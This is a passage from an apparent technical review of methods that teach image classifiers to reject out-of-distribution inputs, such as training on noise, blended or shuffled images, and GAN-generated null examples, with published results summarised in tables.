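| MNIST | Adversarial noise | 3.1% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
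| SVHN | Classroom photographs | 94.5% | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| SVHN | Adversarial noise | 0.4% | 6.2% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.0% | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial noise | 0.0% | 1.5% | 99.8% |

When the known classes were digits, training on noise helped with every other kind of image, though only a little with letters. When the known classes were varied photographs, it helped with house numbers but hardly at all with other photographs. Whether the method appears to work can therefore depend on the test set. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, CEDA looks like a large success when tested on SVHN and a failure when tested on CIFAR-100.

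MNIST was also the only dataset on which CEDA withstood adversarial noise, possibly because its images are mostly black and a mid-grey pixel changed by 0.3 is still much lighter than black.

Hein and colleagues were surprised that ACET lowered confidence on adversarial versions of the real test images, even though the network had never trained on any. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on these images fell from about 100% to 63%, but the AUROC was still 51%, close to chance. On SVHN, the AUROC reached 78%. Searching for the worst case around noise may make the network less sensitive to small changes in general, which could lower confidence near real images without any null examples there.

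### Noise added to real images

Noised copies seem to solve the distance problem. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 moves a digit by about 5.6, as far as the adversarial change above. A smaller standard deviation keeps the copy closer to the original.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tried noised copies as null examples in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The classifier quickly memorised the noise as a statistical pattern and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. They gave no figures for this attempt, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly they tested it. They limited their conclusion to complex known classes, which is consistent with the difference between digits and photographs in Hein and colleagues' results.

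A likely explanation is geometric. Two black-and-white digits that differ in 100 pixels are a distance of 10 apart. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel moves the first digit 5.6 in total, but typically only 0.2 along the line towards the second, or 2% of the way. An attacker who shifts each of the 100 differing pixels by 0.2 in the right direction covers 20% of the way. Noised copies are therefore close to the data, but they lie in directions almost unrelated to the other classes. Because they all contain speckle, a network can learn to reject only speckle.

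Training on real photographs generalizes better to other kinds of input than training on noise does. When Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on photographs from the web, its AUROC on noise made of random extreme pixel values rose from 79.9% to 99.8%, although the null training examples included no noise. Training on noise barely helped Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks reject photographs other than house numbers.

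Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, argued for training on noised copies of the real data. They hypothesised that a network only needs to learn high uncertainty near the boundary of its training data, and that the uncertainty will spread to all other OOD inputs. Their networks predict a number and a range of uncertainty. One term of the loss fits the real data, and another pulls the prediction on each noised input towards a wide bell curve. They centred that curve on the original answer so that the network became less certain without having to change the number it predicts.

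The first test used a wavy curve with one input variable, where training points could come only from two separate bands. Networks trained without noise became overconfident outside the bands, and noise training prevented this. The second test was to predict flight delays from eight input variables. Each network started with 10 labelled flights and repeatedly chose 10 more from a pool of 700,000, and those trained with noise gave better predictions for later flights. A Bayesian network, which treats some of its weights as uncertain, had a smaller error with noise at every noise level tested. When the networks trained on all 700,000 flights, noise no longer helped. The typical error was 24.6 minutes without it and 24.7 with it.

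The number of input variables probably accounts for much of the disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues. In one dimension, noise can only move a point left or right, so noised copies cover both sides of the data. With $d$ variables, the part of a random step that lies along any given direction is typically $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the step's length. This fraction is 35% for the eight flight variables, 3.6% for an MNIST digit and 1.8% for a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values. Hafner and colleagues left image classification to future work and suggested using correlated noise for it, such as blends of training images.

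Even in low dimensions, uncertainty does not always spread outward, as Vernekar and colleagues found with the uniform target in their two-dimensional experiment.

### What noise is used for now

Researchers still train on noise, often in combination with other methods. In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, Regmi (2026) makes null examples from the training images, in one version by randomly shuffling their pixels. The method is meant for hard cases, such as OOD images that differ from a known class only in fine detail. Regmi plots the internal features of a CIFAR-10 network trained with the shuffled version. The features of CIFAR-10 images overlap less with those of iSUN, a set of scene photographs, than they do after ordinary training. This is some evidence that shuffled pixels can help with photographs, though Regmi counts iSUN among the conventional, easier tests.

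*Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026) presents GUIDE, a method that attaches a small second model to an existing classifier to assess its reliability. The classifier and its class regions stay unchanged. GUIDE identifies the classifier's most important internal features, then uses them to build a graded series of noise-based training examples from which the second model learns when to be uncertain. Barker and colleagues report better detection of OOD inputs (about 77%) and adversarial attacks (about 80%), with no loss of performance on in-distribution inputs.

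In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) train a network on Gaussian noise before it sees any real images, drawing a random class label for each sample. The labels carry no information, so the network cannot learn to predict them. The average cross-entropy loss on a noise image equals the null term with a uniform target, so random labels teach the network to score all classes equally. After this warm-up, the network trains only on real images.

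Cheon and Paik argue that much overconfidence is present before training starts, because randomly initialised networks strongly favor some classes. After the warm-up, confidence began near chance and then rose roughly in step with accuracy. The warm-up narrowed the gap between the two at every network depth and training-set size they tried, with the largest improvement in deep networks trained on little data. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, a release from their university, KAIST.

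The main benefit is better calibration, meaning that confidence more closely matches the rate of correct answers on the known classes. OOD detection also improved, but the networks had only two to six fully connected layers and were trained on at most 32,000 images. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they did not test the method on larger models or standard benchmarks. They tested OOD detection on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a pairing on which CEDA had also done well, though it had not helped with CIFAR-100.

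## Does training on blended and shuffled images work?

Averaging two digits gives an image that belongs to neither class and lies directly between them, where random noise almost never falls. Shuffling the pieces of a digit keeps its black and white pixels but breaks up its shape. Training on either kind of null example changes how a network treats altered digits far more than training on noise does, though not always for the reason their designers intended. With photographs, blending modestly improves rejection of unfamiliar classes that closely resemble the known ones.

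### Mixed and shuffled digits

After the three-pixel experiment, Roos trained networks on MNIST with eleven outputs, one for each digit and one for null. Some null examples were uniform noise. Others were mixed digits, each the pixel-by-pixel mean of two digits from different classes. The rest were single digits cut into square tiles and shuffled. The tiles were 1, 2, 4, 7 or 14 pixels wide, so the largest left whole quarters of a digit intact.

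Roos trained 30 networks on each of the seven possible combinations of the three kinds of null example, plus 30 baseline networks without null examples. For the null-trained networks, null examples made up about half of each training batch. All eight types of network scored about 99% on unaltered test digits, with the null-trained ones slightly behind the baseline.

Roos made attack images by applying the fast gradient sign method to the baseline networks. For each of 1,000 digits per run, he searched for the smallest change per pixel, $\epsilon$, that made the baseline network err. The most common values were near 0.2, and more than 80% were below 0.4. Roos then tested null-trained networks on the same images. Those trained on a variety of null examples rejected most of the images and almost never mistook one digit for another.

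A further test varied $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1:

| Null examples in training | Where the network rarely mistook one digit for another |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise only | Only slightly better than the baseline |
| Mixed digits | $\epsilon$ up to about 0.6 |
| Shuffled digits | $\epsilon$ from about 0.5 upwards |
| Mixed and shuffled digits | The whole range |

However, the best networks rejected nearly every image with an $\epsilon$ above 0.1, including many that people read easily. The attacks were also fairly weak, because Roos computed them all against the undefended baseline rather than the networks that had learned to reject.

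### Corners, faces and grey pixels

An MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional cube, with one dimension per pixel, and a purely black-and-white image sits at a corner of that cube. Two such digits that differ in 100 pixels are 10 apart. Their average has 100 mid-grey pixels, and its other 684 pixels match both digits. It lies in the middle of one of the cube's faces, 5 away from each digit, whereas uniform noise is typically about 16 away from each digit.

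The attack also moves images along the faces. It pushes every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$, but a black or white pixel can only move towards the opposite colour. If half of the pushes are in that direction, an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 turns 392 pixels slightly grey. At 0.5 those pixels are mid-grey, like the ones in a mixed digit. At 1 they reach the opposite colour, so the image is black and white again but at a different corner.

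Roos explains the results by saying that mixed digits lie on the faces and cover small and medium changes, while shuffled digits lie near corners and so cover the large changes that move an image to a corner where no digit belongs.

The aim was to give each digit a tighter and more "semantically meaningful" region. But an image is near a corner exactly when it has little grey. A network trained on mixed digits could therefore have learned to classify images with a lot of grey as null, whatever they show. Roos did not test this, so what follows is inference from the published results.

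The distances between images give some support to the grey-pixel explanation. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, an altered digit is about 2 from its original but, in the 100-pixel example, at least 4.3 from the average of the original and the other digit. A classifier that relied on overall distance would accept the altered digit, yet the best networks rejected nearly everything above this $\epsilon$. They had probably learned some feature that altered digits share with null examples but not with clean digits, and widespread faint grey is an obvious candidate.

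This explanation is consistent with the result that training only on uniform noise gave little protection, even though noise is mostly grey. A network can reject noise with a limit of several hundred grey pixels, but a mixed digit may have only 100, so rejecting it requires a much lower limit.

The other results are better evidence against the greyness explanation. A shuffled digit has exactly the same pixel values as the original, so a network can't reject it for being grey and has to use the arrangement of the pixels. (It could do this by detecting broken strokes at the tile edges, without recognizing the digit's shape.) The mixed-digit networks also began to fail above an $\epsilon$ of 0.6. Pixels changed by 0.6 are as far from pure black or white as pixels changed by 0.4, where the protection held, so a rule that only measured greyness would treat the two alike. These networks probably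 learned to use greyness along with other features.

Two sets of test images would give strong evidence of whether a network relies on shape or greyness. The first would contain ordinary digits drawn in mid-grey. A mid-grey 7 is the average of a 7 and a blank image, so it has about as much grey as a mixed digit, but it is still easy to read. The second would contain pairs of digits drawn on top of each other in pure white, with no added grey and no single correct reading. A network that relies on shape should accept the grey digits and reject the overlaid pairs, and one that relies on greyness should do the reverse.

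Roos suggests also training on noisy digits that keep their correct labels. In terms of the density ratio, this would put real data among the grey images, so greyness alone would no longer separate null examples from digits.

### Averaged digits before deep networks

Averaged digits were already in use in 2006, for a different purpose. Weston, Collobert and colleagues (2006), in *Inference with the Universum*, wanted to classify 5s and 8s more accurately, not to reject anything. A Universum is a collection of inputs from the same domain that belong to neither class. Their classifier was a support vector machine whose score $f(x)$ is positive for one digit and negative for the other. They added a penalty for each Universum example $z$:

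$$C_U \sum_{z} \max\big(0,\; |f(z)| - \delta\big)$$

Here $C_U$ sets the weight of the penalty and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. The penalty pulls $f(z)$ towards zero, which is its value on the boundary between the classes. This is the two-class counterpart of the uniform target. The test errors, in percent, were:

| Universum | 500 training digits | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
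| None | 1.96 | 1.38 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Uniform noise | 1.95 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Averages of a 5 and an 8 | 1.68 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| The other eight digits | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Averages helped about as much as real images of other digits, and noise made almost no difference.

*An Analysis of Inference with the Universum*, by Sinz, Chapelle and colleagues, explains why the choice of Universum matters. It proves that if every Universum example must score exactly zero, the classifier behaves like an ordinary support vector machine that ignores every direction in which those examples differ from one another. If each example is the average of a 5 and an 8, the examples differ only in the ways that 5s differ from other 5s and 8s from other 8s, such as slant. A classifier trained with many of these averages therefore learns to disregard variations in handwriting that don't help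 to tell a 5 from an 8. Noise varies equally in all directions, so training with it doesn't teach the classifier to disregard any particular kind of variation.

Sinz and colleagues trained on 1,000 images of digits and used one other digit at a time as the Universum. The error was 1.42% without a Universum, 1.05% with 3s and 1.11% with 6s. These two digits reduced the error most, and they were also the two that an ordinary support vector machine scored closest to its boundary.

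A reject class creates nearly the opposite incentive to the Universum, because it rewards the network for finding any feature that separates null examples from real ones, including greyness. The accuracy gains from the Universum are therefore not evidence that training on averaged digits teaches a network to reject the right inputs.

### The same blend with two kinds of label

Most blending in image classification today has nothing to do with null examples. In mixup, a common training technique, the network trains on blends of random pairs of images and on matching blends of their labels:

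$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Each training step draws the mixing proportion $\lambda$ at random, and the setting $\alpha$ controls how often the blends are close to even.

In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) tested whether mixup makes networks less overconfident. In a network trained on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, mixup raised the AUROC for detecting ImageNet photographs of other classes from 80.6% to 83.3%. For Gaussian noise, it raised the AUROC from 73.3% to 95.9%, although the network had not trained on noise. These figures come from one architecture and two kinds of OOD input.

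Training on blended images improved calibration only when the labels were blended too. When Thulasidasan and colleagues gave each blend the full label of the nearer class, the improvement disappeared.

Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023), in *LORD*, instead use blends as null examples. They blend two inputs from different classes, keep $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and label the result as unknown. Along the straight line from one image to the other, mixup's labels train the network to lower its confidence gradually to 50% at the midpoint and then raise it again. With a 90% threshold, a network that matched those labels would reject the middle 80% of the line. The unknown label trains the network to change abruptly near the middle, from the first class to rejection and then to the second class. Koch and colleagues prefer these steep boundaries because earlier work had found that mixup's smoother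 ones increase the risk of accepting unknown inputs.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, with 60 known classes and 20 unseen ones. A pretrained network first turned each image into a list of 1,792 features, and they blended these features instead of pixels. The results depended heavily on the classifier that came next:

- An extreme value machine, which models how far each class extends, improved with every way of using the blends. With a reject class, it even did better than the same model trained on real images from 20 further classes.
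- A neural network gained nothing from blends with a reject class. With a uniform target, its AUROC rose steadily as the number of blends grew. But at a strict threshold that accepts only 1% of unknown images, it did worse for a time on the known ones.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier and one of the two support vector machines got worse.

The network was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes all the CIFAR-100 classes. Koch and colleagues argue that the test is still fair, in part because the classifier itself was not trained on ImageNet. But the network's features may separate the "unknown" classes better than they would separate truly new ones.

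### When a blend lands on a real class

Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, point out that a blend of two classes may fall within a third class that lies between them. Digits are a likely example. Weston and colleagues noticed that a 3 covers most of the strokes that 5s and 8s share. Those strokes stay bright when a 5 and an 8 are averaged, so the result may look somewhat like a 3. This did no harm in their experiment because 3 was not one of the classes. If a classifier had to read all ten digits, labelling such blends as null would push it towards rejecting real 3s.

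The ideal classifier can reject almost all of a class in this way. Suppose three equally common classes sit on a line at 0, 5 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the training data are null examples, made by averaging one example from each of two different classes. A third of these null examples come from the two outer classes and centre on 5, as the middle class does. Averaging reduces their standard deviation from 1 to about 0.71, so they are packed more tightly than the real members of that class. By the density-ratio formula, the ideal reject score at 5 is 59%. The other null examples centre on 2.5 and 7.5, so null examples are denser than real ones throughout the middle class. The ideal classifier therefore rejects practically all of that class, but only about 9% of each outer class.

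Images have many more dimensions, and a pixel average usually has faint strokes that no real image has, so a blend should match a real image exactly much less often. Shuffling carries a small risk of the same kind, because one of the 24 possible orders of four large tiles restores the digit. If Roos did not exclude that order, about 1 in 120 shuffled images was an intact digit with a null label. For a network trained on shuffled digits alone, this would raise the ideal reject score of a real digit to only 0.8%.

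Mixup has a version of this problem called manifold intrusion, in which a blend resembles a real image but carries a different label. Thulasidasan and colleagues link it to the underconfidence they saw when blends often mixed two images in nearly equal parts. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.9 percentage points at an $\alpha$ of 0.4 and 10 points at an $\alpha$ of 1.

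Zhou and colleagues try to avoid collisions by blending inside the network. They run two images from different classes through the first part of the network, blend their hidden features, label the blend as the reject class, and send it through the remaining layers. The pairs come from reshuffling the current training batch, so the method takes little extra time. Unlike pixels, which are fixed, the hidden features are still being learned, so the network can rearrange them to keep the blends apart from the real classes.

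They also train the reject output on real images, to score second only to the correct class. On an image from an unknown class, no known class should score well, so the reject output should score highest. The reject output is in effect a threshold that varies with the input.

In *LORD*, the features are fixed before the classifier trains, so training cannot adjust them to separate the blends from the known classes. Koch and colleagues instead discard any blend whose distance from the centre of a known class is below a chosen fraction of the average distance between class centres. With strict filtering, the nearest-neighbour classifier went from losing performance to gaining up to 3.4% in AUROC, which suggests that blends overlapping the known classes had caused most of the earlier loss. Filtering did little for the neural network, and the strictest setting made it worse. Blends close to the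 known classes can be the most informative, so a filter that removes overlapping blends may also remove useful examples.

### Blending with real outliers

Another way to reduce collisions is to blend a known image with an unrelated photograph. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) developed this method in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* for classifiers with many similar classes, such as bird species. They had found that ordinary Outlier Exposure did not help these classifiers reject a new species. In the network's feature space, the unrelated photographs surrounded far OOD images but missed much of the area where new species fell. Blends of birds with unrelated photographs reached into that area.

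The label of each blend mixes the known class with the uniform target in the same proportions as the images. If an image from one of 150 known classes makes up 70% of a blend, the target score for that class is about 70%, and the remaining 30% is spread equally over all 150 classes. As the known image's share drops to zero, the target score for its class falls steadily to chance, or 1 in 150.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on collections of aircraft, car, butterfly and bird images. For each collection, they held back some classes as near OOD images and used the other three collections as far OOD images. They removed all related pictures from the outliers. The table gives the percentage of OOD images rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of known images, averaged over three choices of held-back classes. Each blend in the last column is one image with a patch of another pasted into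 it.

| Known classes | OOD images | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | Cut-and-paste blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Other aircraft | 21.4 | 20.1 | 29.5 |
| Cars | Other cars | 56.1 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| Butterflies | Other butterflies | 32.8 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Birds | Other birds | 22.4 | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Aircraft | Other collections | 71.2 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Cars | Other collections | 87.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
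| Butterflies | Other collections | 88.5 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Birds | Other collections | 68.7 | 98.0 | 91.9 |

Blending improved near-OOD detection in every collection, while training on plain outliers slightly reduced it. But even with blending, the bird classifier accepted almost three-quarters of the images of unfamiliar species, and it rejected fewer far-OOD images than it did with plain Outlier Exposure.

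Semi-transparent blends gave gains similar to those from cut-and-paste blends, but mostly smaller. Cut-and-paste blends contain no transparent overlays, so their gains can't depend on the network learning to detect overlays. The network might have learned to detect the edges of pasted patches, but the near OOD test images had no such edges, so that cue alone can't explain why it rejected more of them.

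Blending also raised accuracy on the known classes by about 1 percentage point on average. Zhang and colleagues suspect that blends made mostly of a known image serve as extra training data, which these collections lack.

Blending known images with each other, without using any outliers, helped less with near OOD images and rarely helped with far ones. Adding ordinary mixup to Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy by up to 10% and could make detection worse than after ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to manifold intrusion, since mixup's blends and the outliers can have similar features but conflicting labels.

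### Catching mistakes as well as strangers

A classifier should also be unsure when it misclassifies an image from a known class. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenMix* that Outlier Exposure makes these mistakes harder to detect, because it also lowers the network's confidence in its correct answers. Like Zhang and colleagues, they blend known images with outliers, but they give the outlier's share of the label to a reject class. At test time, they use only the scores of the known classes.

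They tested each part separately on CIFAR-10. Here AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and the next column gives the percentage of wrong answers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct ones.

| Training | AUROC (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 43.3 | 94.3 |
| Outliers with a reject class | 91.2 | 40.0 | 94.0 |
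| Blends with a uniform target | 87.1 | 61.8 | 93.8 |
| Blends with a reject class (OpenMix) | 92.1 | 39.6 | 95.0 |

Training on blends with a uniform target, essentially Zhang and colleagues' recipe, was clearly harmful here. Zhu and colleagues argue that a uniform target confines each class to too small a part of the feature space, which puts hard images too close to easy ones. A reject class avoids this because blending does not reduce the network's confidence in one real class relative to the others.

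The ranking changes for OOD detection. Averaged over six OOD image sets, the same type of network had an FPR95 of 51.7% after ordinary training, 39.7% with OpenMix and 5.3% with plain Outlier Exposure. Most of these images were far OOD, such as textures, house numbers and scenes. Unblended outliers appear to work much better on such images. Blends are more useful close to the known classes, where both new species and the classifier's own mistakes tend to fall.

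### Mixing logits and features

In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) mix logits instead of images. They compute the logits of a known image and an outlier separately, mix them, and train the network to match the mixed logits to the mixed label. On its own, this was worse than blending the images, with an FPR95 on birds of 12.8% compared with 3.5%. A likely reason is that the network never processes a blended image, so training adds no null examples between the known images and the outliers.

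Shinohara and colleagues then added a consistency term, which penalises any difference between the mixed logits and the logits of the blended image. With this term, the results on three collections were:

| Known classes | Method | FPR95 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Blended images | 3.5 | 84.9 |
| Birds | Blended images + consistency | 0.4 | 79.6 |
| Birds | Mixed logits + consistency | 0.8 | 81.5 |
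| Aircraft | Blended images | 1.2 | 88.7 |
| Aircraft | Blended images + consistency | 0.5 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft | Mixed logits + consistency | 0.0 | 89.2 |
| Butterflies | Blended images | 1.4 | 88.5 |
| Butterflies | Blended images + consistency | 1.6 | 87.6 |
| Butterflies | Mixed logits + consistency | 1.0 | 87.6 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the consistency term, which also helps with ordinary blended images on two of the three collections. On birds, it lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points compared with blended images alone.

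Shinohara and colleagues' absolute figures are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. They say that they also test on held-back classes, but their bird classifier trained on blended images accepted only 3.5% of OOD images, whereas Zhang and colleagues' classifier accepted about 73% of unfamiliar birds. The size of this gap suggests that the OOD images in the 2025 test were much easier to reject, so its results are more reliable for comparing methods than for measuring near-OOD detection.

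*Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) applies mixing to systems that combine two kinds of input. Its method, Feature Mixing, makes null examples by randomly swapping features between the two. The swapped features stay in the same numerical space but tend to have values that are unusual for their new positions. Suppose one feature has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 4. If we divide each average squared deviation by the normal variance for its position, the results add up to 2 before the swap and $4/1 + 1/4 = 4.25$ after it. The paper includes a proof that swapped examples lie farther from the centre of the real data on average. An individual swapped example can still fall among the real data, and swapping two features with the same mean and variance does not produce this increase.

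## Do images from generative adversarial networks work better?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator is trained to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. GAN images can be new and realistic, so they might fill the space just outside the known classes better than noise or blends.

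An ordinary GAN, however, is trained to match the real data, which is the wrong goal here. If it succeeded perfectly, $q$ would equal $p$, and with equal weights the ideal reject score would be 50% for every real input. The generator therefore has to produce images that differ slightly from the real data.

### Aiming for the edge of the data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a classifier $S$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ together on one objective:

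$$\min_G \max_D \min_S \;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{known}}\big[-\log S_y(x)\big]}_{\text{classification}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim G}\big[\text{KL}(U \,\|\, S(z))\big]}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{known}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(z))\big]}_{\text{realism}}$$

The classification term is the usual loss on real images. The uncertainty term, weighted by $\beta$, applies the uniform target $U$ to each generated image $z$. The classifier lowers this term by evening out its scores on the generated images. The generator lowers it by moving its images to places where the scores are already even, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that real data are rare there. The realism term keeps the images from drifting too far from the data, because the discriminator easily detects images that look nothing like real ones.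 Together, the uncertainty and realism terms should leave the generated images at the low-density edge of the data. Each training step updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier.

Lee and colleagues wanted null examples at the edge of the real data because they expected to need fewer there. In a two-dimensional test, a classifier trained with 100 null points spread over a square from −50 to 50 was overconfident around the real data. With 100 points from a square spanning −20 to 20, it was confident only on the data.

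Their main tests used photographs. The table gives the percentage of OOD images rejected when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. TinyImageNet contains small photographs of 200 kinds of object, and LSUN contains scenes. The last column shows results with real images as the null examples, using house numbers (SVHN) for the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 photographs for the house-number classifier.

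| Known classes | OOD images | Ordinary training | Joint GAN training | Real null images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 25.4 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 35.0 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 39.1 | 10.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 90.1 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 98.9 | 100.0 |

Joint training helped in every pairing and did not reduce accuracy on the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it also generalized better than training on house numbers, which taught the classifier to reject little else.

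The CIFAR-10 results are less impressive in absolute terms. The ordinary network did unusually poorly on house numbers, with a below-chance AUROC of 46.6%. Joint training raised this to 66.8%, but Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 85.0% on the same pair of datasets.

Lee and colleagues also used OOD images to tune the method, though not to train it. They used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate from 126 combinations, and reported the best test result for each method. The table therefore shows how well the method can perform when its designer has examples of the OOD images it will receive.

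*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) later reported smaller gains from a GAN method. With MNIST digits as the known classes, the AUROC on handwritten letters rose from 89.2% with ordinary training to 92.8% with the GAN method. On greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell from 99.7% to 99.1%.

### Gaps along the edge

Lee and colleagues also demonstrated their generator in two dimensions, where its points surrounded two clusters of real data. But the classifier guiding the generator had already been trained on null points from a square around the clusters. Vernekar and colleagues pointed out that this training had already given the classifier the information the generator was supposed to supply.

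Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment without this head start. After much tuning, the generated points lay close to the clusters, but they left parts of the edge empty and varied little. The researchers think the objective rewards points for being near the data and hard to classify, but does not require them to cover the whole edge.

Lee and colleagues tried an extra penalty on similarity between generated images to make them more varied. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the penalty raised the share of TinyImageNet images rejected from 35.0% to 44.8%, but lowered the share of house-number images rejected from 25.4% to 13.2%.

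*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The rebuilt images form a low-dimensional surface in pixel space. Some null examples came from codes at the edge of each class, at the distance that encloses 95% of its training data. Others were training images moved a short distance off the surface at right angles. Every training image can supply such examples, so they cover the data more evenly.

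With MNIST digits as the known classes and the threshold set to accept 95% of them, this method wrongly accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters, compared with 31.0% for Lee and colleagues' method. Better coverage may not fully explain the difference, because the new method also used a reject class instead of a uniform target.

Another problem is that some of these null examples should still be readable digits, even though they are labeled as belonging to no class. The sideways moves had a length of at most 1, which is about 0.04 per pixel when spread over 784 pixels, and they mostly changed the background, so they should add only faint speckle.

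### Searching for confident mistakes

Lee and colleagues' generator is trained to produce images on which the classifier already has low confidence, so training the classifier on them may change little. In *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, Sricharan and Srivastava (2018) instead trained the generator to maximise the uncertainty and realism terms that Lee and colleagues minimised. This pushes it towards images that the classifier confidently assigns to a class but the discriminator identifies as not real data. The classifier is then trained to give low confidence on those images, so the generator has to produce others that are still classified with high confidence.

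They compared the two generators on handwritten characters in 47 classes. Lee and colleagues' generator mostly produced complete characters. The reversed one produced clear fragments of characters, similar to the wrongly cut pieces of postal codes in Denker and Burges's work. The fragments are better null examples, since a complete character usually belongs to a known class.

On clothing images, the reversed method did almost as well as a classifier trained with clothing images as its null examples. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, its AUROC averaged about 12% higher than that of Lee and colleagues' method across three OOD datasets. All these OOD images were fairly far from the known classes. The reversed objective has no term that keeps generated images near the data, so it is less clear how well the method would handle OOD images closer to the known classes.

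### Making new classes out of old ones

Research on open-set recognition usually tests a classifier on new classes of the same general kind as the known ones, such as digits it has never seen. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, made null examples for this task by mixing known classes inside a GAN. Their method, G-OpenMax, works as follows:

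1. Train an ordinary classifier on the known classes, and train a generator that receives a class code along with its random numbers.
2. Give the generator mixed codes, such as 60% "3" and 40% "5".
3. Treat the class with the largest share as the image's label, and keep the image if the classifier predicts something else.
4. Train a new classifier with the kept images as a reject class.
5. Adjust its scores with OpenMax, an earlier method that lowers a class's score when the network's internal response is unusually far from the average for that class.

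G-OpenMax recognised unknown classes up to about 10 percentage points more accurately than OpenMax alone on handwritten digits and symbols. A generator trained only on the digits 2 to 7 produced shapes resembling 8s and 9s. However, the check in step 3 is imperfect. If a mixture that is mostly "3" produces a good 5, the classifier's answer differs from the assigned label, so a real member of a known class becomes a null example.

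With ImageNet photographs, the mixtures turned into unrealistic objects or collapsed into a single class, and they brought no obvious improvement. Ge and colleagues suggest that photographs of different classes share too few features for the generator to recombine.

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, started from a real image and looked for the smallest change that would take it out of every known class. An encoder $E$ turns the image $x$ into a code, and gradient descent then searches for a nearby code $h$ that minimises

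$$\|h - E(x)\|^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{c=1}^{N} e^{l_c(G(h))}\Big)$$

The squared distance keeps the new image similar to the original. The logarithm is the loss for an imaginary "unknown" class whose logit is fixed at 0, so this loss falls as the known classes' logits fall. With six known classes, one logit of 5 and the rest very low give "unknown" a probability of 0.7%, while six logits of −3 give it 77%. The generator turns the final code into an image. Neal and colleagues made 6,400 such images and used them as a reject class when training a classifier.

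They measured AUROC on classes held back from training and averaged it over five random choices of known classes. Their version of G-OpenMax used the same generator as their method.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| OpenMax | 98.1 | 89.4 | 69.5 | 57.6 |
| G-OpenMax | 98.4 | 89.6 | 67.5 | 58.0 |
| Counterfactual images | 98.8 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 58.6 |

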